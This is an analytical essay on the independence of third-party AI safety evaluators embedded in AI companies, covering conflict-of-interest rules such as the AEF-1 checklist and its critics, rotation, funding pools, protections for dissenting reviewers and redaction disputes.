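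The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter dated September 18, sets stricter terms for evaluators who work inside a company. More than 100 people signed it, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The heads of several evaluation groups also signed, and they would gain work and influence if companies accepted the terms.

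The signatories say embedded evaluators should not be owned or governed by the leading AI companies, do other significant business with them, or receive payment that depends on what they find. The ban on other business seems to exclude Accenture, which sells services built on Claude. The signatories also want companies to admit several organisations with different viewpoints and let them publish their disagreements with one another and with the company's staff. Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees in comparable roles and be able to speak to the board without going through management. They should also have some protection from lawsuits meant to punish them, and funding that would continue after an unflattering report.

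The letter does not rule out the developer paying reviewers, as long as the fee doesn't depend on their findings. In Gujarat, plants could sometimes make payment depend on the report, but an auditor who merely hoped the plant would rehire her also had reason to be lenient. The signatories' demand for secure funding partly addresses this, though they don't say who would provide the money.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds rules on auditors' shareholdings and a scale of assurance levels. The scale would let readers distinguish a brief audit from continuous checking designed to hold up even if the company tried to deceive its auditors. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body to handle evaluators' accreditation, funding and independence. The federation says AI safety claims still rely entirely on evaluations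 by the companies themselves or by vendors they select. This is slightly overstated because government institutes also test some models, but most outside evaluators do work by invitation.

Governments are considering rules too. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) covers state and federal bills, executive actions and industry plans. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop the EU's AI Office held on evaluators' qualifications and independence. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than it protects people. For example, a company could answer every criticism by pointing to an assessment it arranged itself.

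Nearly all of these measures mainly aim to reduce the influence of money. The table gives a judgment of how far each could also reduce the influence of social ties and of belief in the developer's mission.

| Measure | Money | Social ties | Belief in the mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on shares and on fees that depend on findings | Yes | No | No |
| Payment from a common pool | Yes | No | No |
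| Protection from lawsuits and loss of funding | Yes | No | No |
| Cooling-off periods between employers | Yes | A little, if friendships fade | No |
| Rotation of reviewers | Yes, by limiting repeat business | Yes | Only if the replacement holds different views |
| An outside body chooses the reviewer | Yes | Partly, since the developer can't pick its friends | Partly, since it can't pick its admirers |
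| Repeat checks of test results | Yes | Yes, for errors that a rerun can expose | Yes, for errors that a rerun can expose |
| Several reviewers who publish their disagreements | Partly | Partly | Yes, if they start from different views |
| Right to report insufficient evidence | No | Partly, since it is easier than an outright refusal | Partly, since trust need not fill the gap |

### The gaps in AEF-1

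After Bak-Coleman published his first article about the Forum's members, people involved in the project contacted him and pointed to AEF-1 as their answer. On December 3, 2026, Bak-Coleman replied with a list of what he considers its loopholes.

He objects first to the checklist's question about employment, which covers only people who work for the developer or a competitor at the time of the evaluation. Someone who left the developer last month, or who has a job offer from it, can answer no. Scientific journals usually look further back. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* counts any relevant interest an author had in the four years before submitting a paper.

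Bak-Coleman gives three examples. One evaluator in METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, but METR answered no to the question about simultaneous employment. Another researcher consulted for OpenAI, is listed as a contributor to its safety document for GPT-4o, and later co-wrote a Transluce report evaluating the same model. A third person left OpenAI, joined METR and is credited in its report on four companies, including OpenAI. Bak-Coleman says the report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention the person's recent employment at OpenAI.

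The first example is less damning than it sounds because Bak-Coleman's source is METR's own disclosures. METR evidently told readers about the job talks even though the checklist question did not require it. AEF-1 also has a general clause under which evaluators should disclose any relevant conflict, which could cover past jobs and pending offers. Still, people filling in a form tend to answer the questions they are asked, and an evaluator who sees nothing wrong with a job offer may not think of it as a conflict. Adding two questions, one on recent work and one on future work, would fix this with very little effort.

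Bak-Coleman also points out that AEF-1 bars the developer under review from controlling the reviewer but does not bar the developer's competitors from doing so. Goodfire, which is advising OpenAI's researchers in the current pilots, received an investment from Anthropic in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds that stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would let Goodfire continue the work. He acknowledges that it is unclear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

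American heart specialists use a stricter rule when they write treatment guidelines. A panel member with ties to the maker of a competing product may discuss the recommendations those ties affect but may not vote on them. FDA panel members with ties to competitors tended to favor the product under review, although the obvious fear is that such ties would make them too harsh on it.

AEF-1 also lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, according to Bak-Coleman. To show how this could combine with job offers and the hope of future access, he invents an evaluator who co-founded an AI company and gave his shares to his sister. The evaluator then set up an evaluation group with money from their father, who had invested in the company. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a well-paid job. Bak-Coleman writes that no specific question in the AEF-1 checklist would reveal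 any of this.

AEF-1 is about 19 pages long, while the conflict-of-interest policy that many medical journals use is about one page. Bak-Coleman found that nearly all of AEF-1's 39 references concern AI, that about a third cite the members' own work, and that it doesn't engage with the older literature on conflicts of interest. This is probably his most useful criticism, since other fields have already dealt with most of the gaps he lists. He goes too far in calling the evaluations "clearly captured", because his examples show incomplete rules and some undisclosed ties but don't show that any verdicts changed.

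His proposed changes would also mostly concern money and employment. An evaluator with no past job or pending offer at the developer, no shares in it and no conflicted donor could pass every question he wants to add and still believe that the developer is humanity's best hope. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge in their paper on independent verification organisations that ideological conflicts are hard to identify.

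A regulator could ask reviewers about their beliefs, but using the answers to exclude people would be dangerous. A government could then keep only the reviewers who shared its view, whether it wanted quick approvals or was worried about AI. It would be safer to have each reviewer state some expectations before she starts, such as how soon a rival will have a similar model and how much harm a delay would do. Readers could then see whether her verdict depended on an assumption they don't share.

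### Rotation and cooling-off periods

Rotation is the most direct remedy for friendships between evaluators and a developer's staff. It also gives reviewers less reason to please the company in the hope of repeat business, since they will have to leave anyway. But Gujarat already had a three-year limit when its auditors were reporting false readings on a large scale. Plants could replace one lenient auditor with another, so rotation probably won't work unless someone other than the developer chooses the replacement.

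Rotating evaluators means losing some of what they have learned about a company. An embedded evaluator has to learn how the company trains its models, where it keeps its records and whom to ask about a strange result. If this took a month, teams that changed every three months would spend a third of their time learning, while teams that changed every two years would spend about 4%. Duflo and colleagues make a similar point about financial auditors, who must learn a client's books, and suggest that assignments longer than a year may suit such work better.

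A developer could keep some continuity by replacing half of a team at a time. The departing members would hand over their notes and raw data, and the newcomers could write down their first impressions before hearing their colleagues' views. This would take little extra work and would give some evidence about whether long-serving evaluators become more lenient.

Rotating evaluators between developers does less to counter the influence of belief, because an evaluator who moves from Anthropic to OpenAI will hear much the same story about urgency and dangerous rivals. The field is also too small for much rotation, and METR already has people working at both companies.

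A cooling-off period of, say, a year would make a job at the reviewed company less tempting, but it might discourage people from becoming evaluators, especially young researchers who expect to work at several AI companies. Paying them during the waiting period would help but add to the cost.

A waiting period for people moving from a developer to an evaluator is harder to justify in such a small field. If evaluators turned the four-year disclosure window that journals use into a ban, it would now reach back to late 2022, before METR became a separate organisation, and would exclude many of the people who know how to test these models. A better compromise would be to require disclosure for four years and bar people from reviewing a former employer for one or two. Neither period has experimental support in AI.

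### Who should pay

If evaluators are paid from a common pool, a developer cannot punish one by withholding her fee. Anthropic concedes that this would be better than paying evaluators itself. Duflo and colleagues raised the money for the pool in their Gujarat study, but a permanent AI scheme would need a steady source, perhaps a charge on every large developer that the developers could not reduce after a critical report.

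A pool works best when an outside body also chooses the reviewer. Suppose two of five qualified evaluators are lenient. A developer that picks its own evaluator can get a lenient one every time, but random assignment would give it one only 40% of the time. Two evaluators drawn at random would both be lenient only 10% of the time. Random assignment would not help if all five were lenient for the same reason, such as a shared belief that the developer must stay ahead.

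Gujarat also had more auditors to choose from. The experiment involved 42 audit firms in its first year, and more wanted to take part than the researchers needed. Few organisations can assess the most advanced AI models, and their skills differ, so a random draw could assign a specialist in deception to judge a biological risk. An outside body would have to draw from a separate short list for each subject, and some lists might contain only one name.

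Charitable funding lets evaluators avoid being paid by developers, but it doesn't always make them financially independent of the industry. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, supports Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident. According to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Redwood runs on a $36 million grant, and the next wave of such money depends on AI companies selling shares to the public. An evaluator that takes no money from developers could therefore still have a bigger budget when developers' shares rise. The effect on any one review is probably small, since nobody at Redwood could expect a favorable sentence to raise share prices. This financial link matters more if the whole field comes to depend on the same few fortunes.

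Public money would break that link, but a government that sees AI as a race with China may want its reviewers to accept the argument about rivals, and could cut their budget if they don't. Several funders with different interests would probably be safer than one, even if the arrangement was less tidy.

### Protection for reviewers who object

A developer rarely needs to sue an evaluator it dislikes, because it can decline to invite her back. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach to allowing independent evaluations will create meaningful oversight. A fixed term would help, as would a rule that an outside body chooses the next reviewer instead of the developer. In Gujarat, a plant under the new rules could not dismiss its auditor to get a better report.

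Reviewers may also need protection from their own employers. The New York Fed dismissed Carmen Segarra, its own examiner at Goldman Sachs, for reasons she and the Fed dispute. An evaluation group that depends on a developer's goodwill may also prefer that its most stubborn employee keep quiet. The Forum's letter covers retaliation by companies but not by evaluators against their own staff. Each group could let any reviewer attach a signed dissent, under the same redaction rules as the main report. The dissent would show outsiders that a disagreement existed, though in a small field it might still hurt its author's career later.

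The right to report insufficient evidence also protects reviewers. Some Gujarat auditors appear to have made up pollution readings within the legal limit because that was cheaper than measuring. An AI safety reviewer who runs out of time, or can't see the logs she needs, may feel similar pressure to fill the gap with her general opinion of the company. She should be able to withhold a verdict without anyone taking that as approval.

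That right needs limits, because reviewers can also use "insufficient evidence" to avoid annoying anyone. The reviewer should name the missing evidence, say whether the developer refused to provide it or nobody had collected it, and explain what result would change her mind. METR came close to this in its May 2026 review of Anthropic's argument about automated research. Such a finding only has force if the developer must respond before release, because otherwise the developer can go ahead and lose little.

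### Disagreement and secrecy

Several evaluators are more useful if their outlooks differ. A developer could admit one team that expects AI to become catastrophically dangerous, another that doubts it, and a third from an older field such as aviation safety. Each team would judge the evidence separately before publishing its conclusion. If all three found the same fault, readers would have good reason to think the finding did not come from one group's beliefs. If they disagreed only about what a rival would do, readers would know the model's test results were not in dispute.

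Reviewers from different organisations may still share views. Bak-Coleman notes that one METR board member, formerly its chief operating officer, was also a founding adviser to Transluce. The two groups could still reach different verdicts, but agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between groups without such ties. Someone choosing a second reviewer should therefore check whether it shares staff, advisers or donors with the first.

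Adding evaluators also gives more people access to a company's secrets and makes its staff spend more time answering the same questions. A second team working off-site from the first team's material would cost much less than a second complete review and would still reveal differences of judgment, but it would see only what the first team passed on.

Secrecy limits how much the public can learn from reviews and, as METR's Ajeya Cotra observed in September 2026, forces outsiders to trust evaluators' judgment. The Forum's letter would allow redactions only through a time-limited process and for listed reasons, including intellectual property, privacy, security and public safety. These terms are narrower than Anthropic's right to redact METR's autumn assessment. But intellectual property covers much of what a company would want to hide, and a developer can describe almost any detail of its training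 as dangerous in a rival's hands.

An outside referee could decide disputed redactions, as judges sometimes do when one side in a lawsuit wants to keep documents secret. The referee would see the full text, and the report would state how many redactions she had allowed and why. A second evaluator could read any evidence that must stay secret and publish whether it supports the first evaluator's conclusion. Readers would still have to trust someone, but they would no longer depend on a single team's judgment, provided the developer had not chosen both teams.
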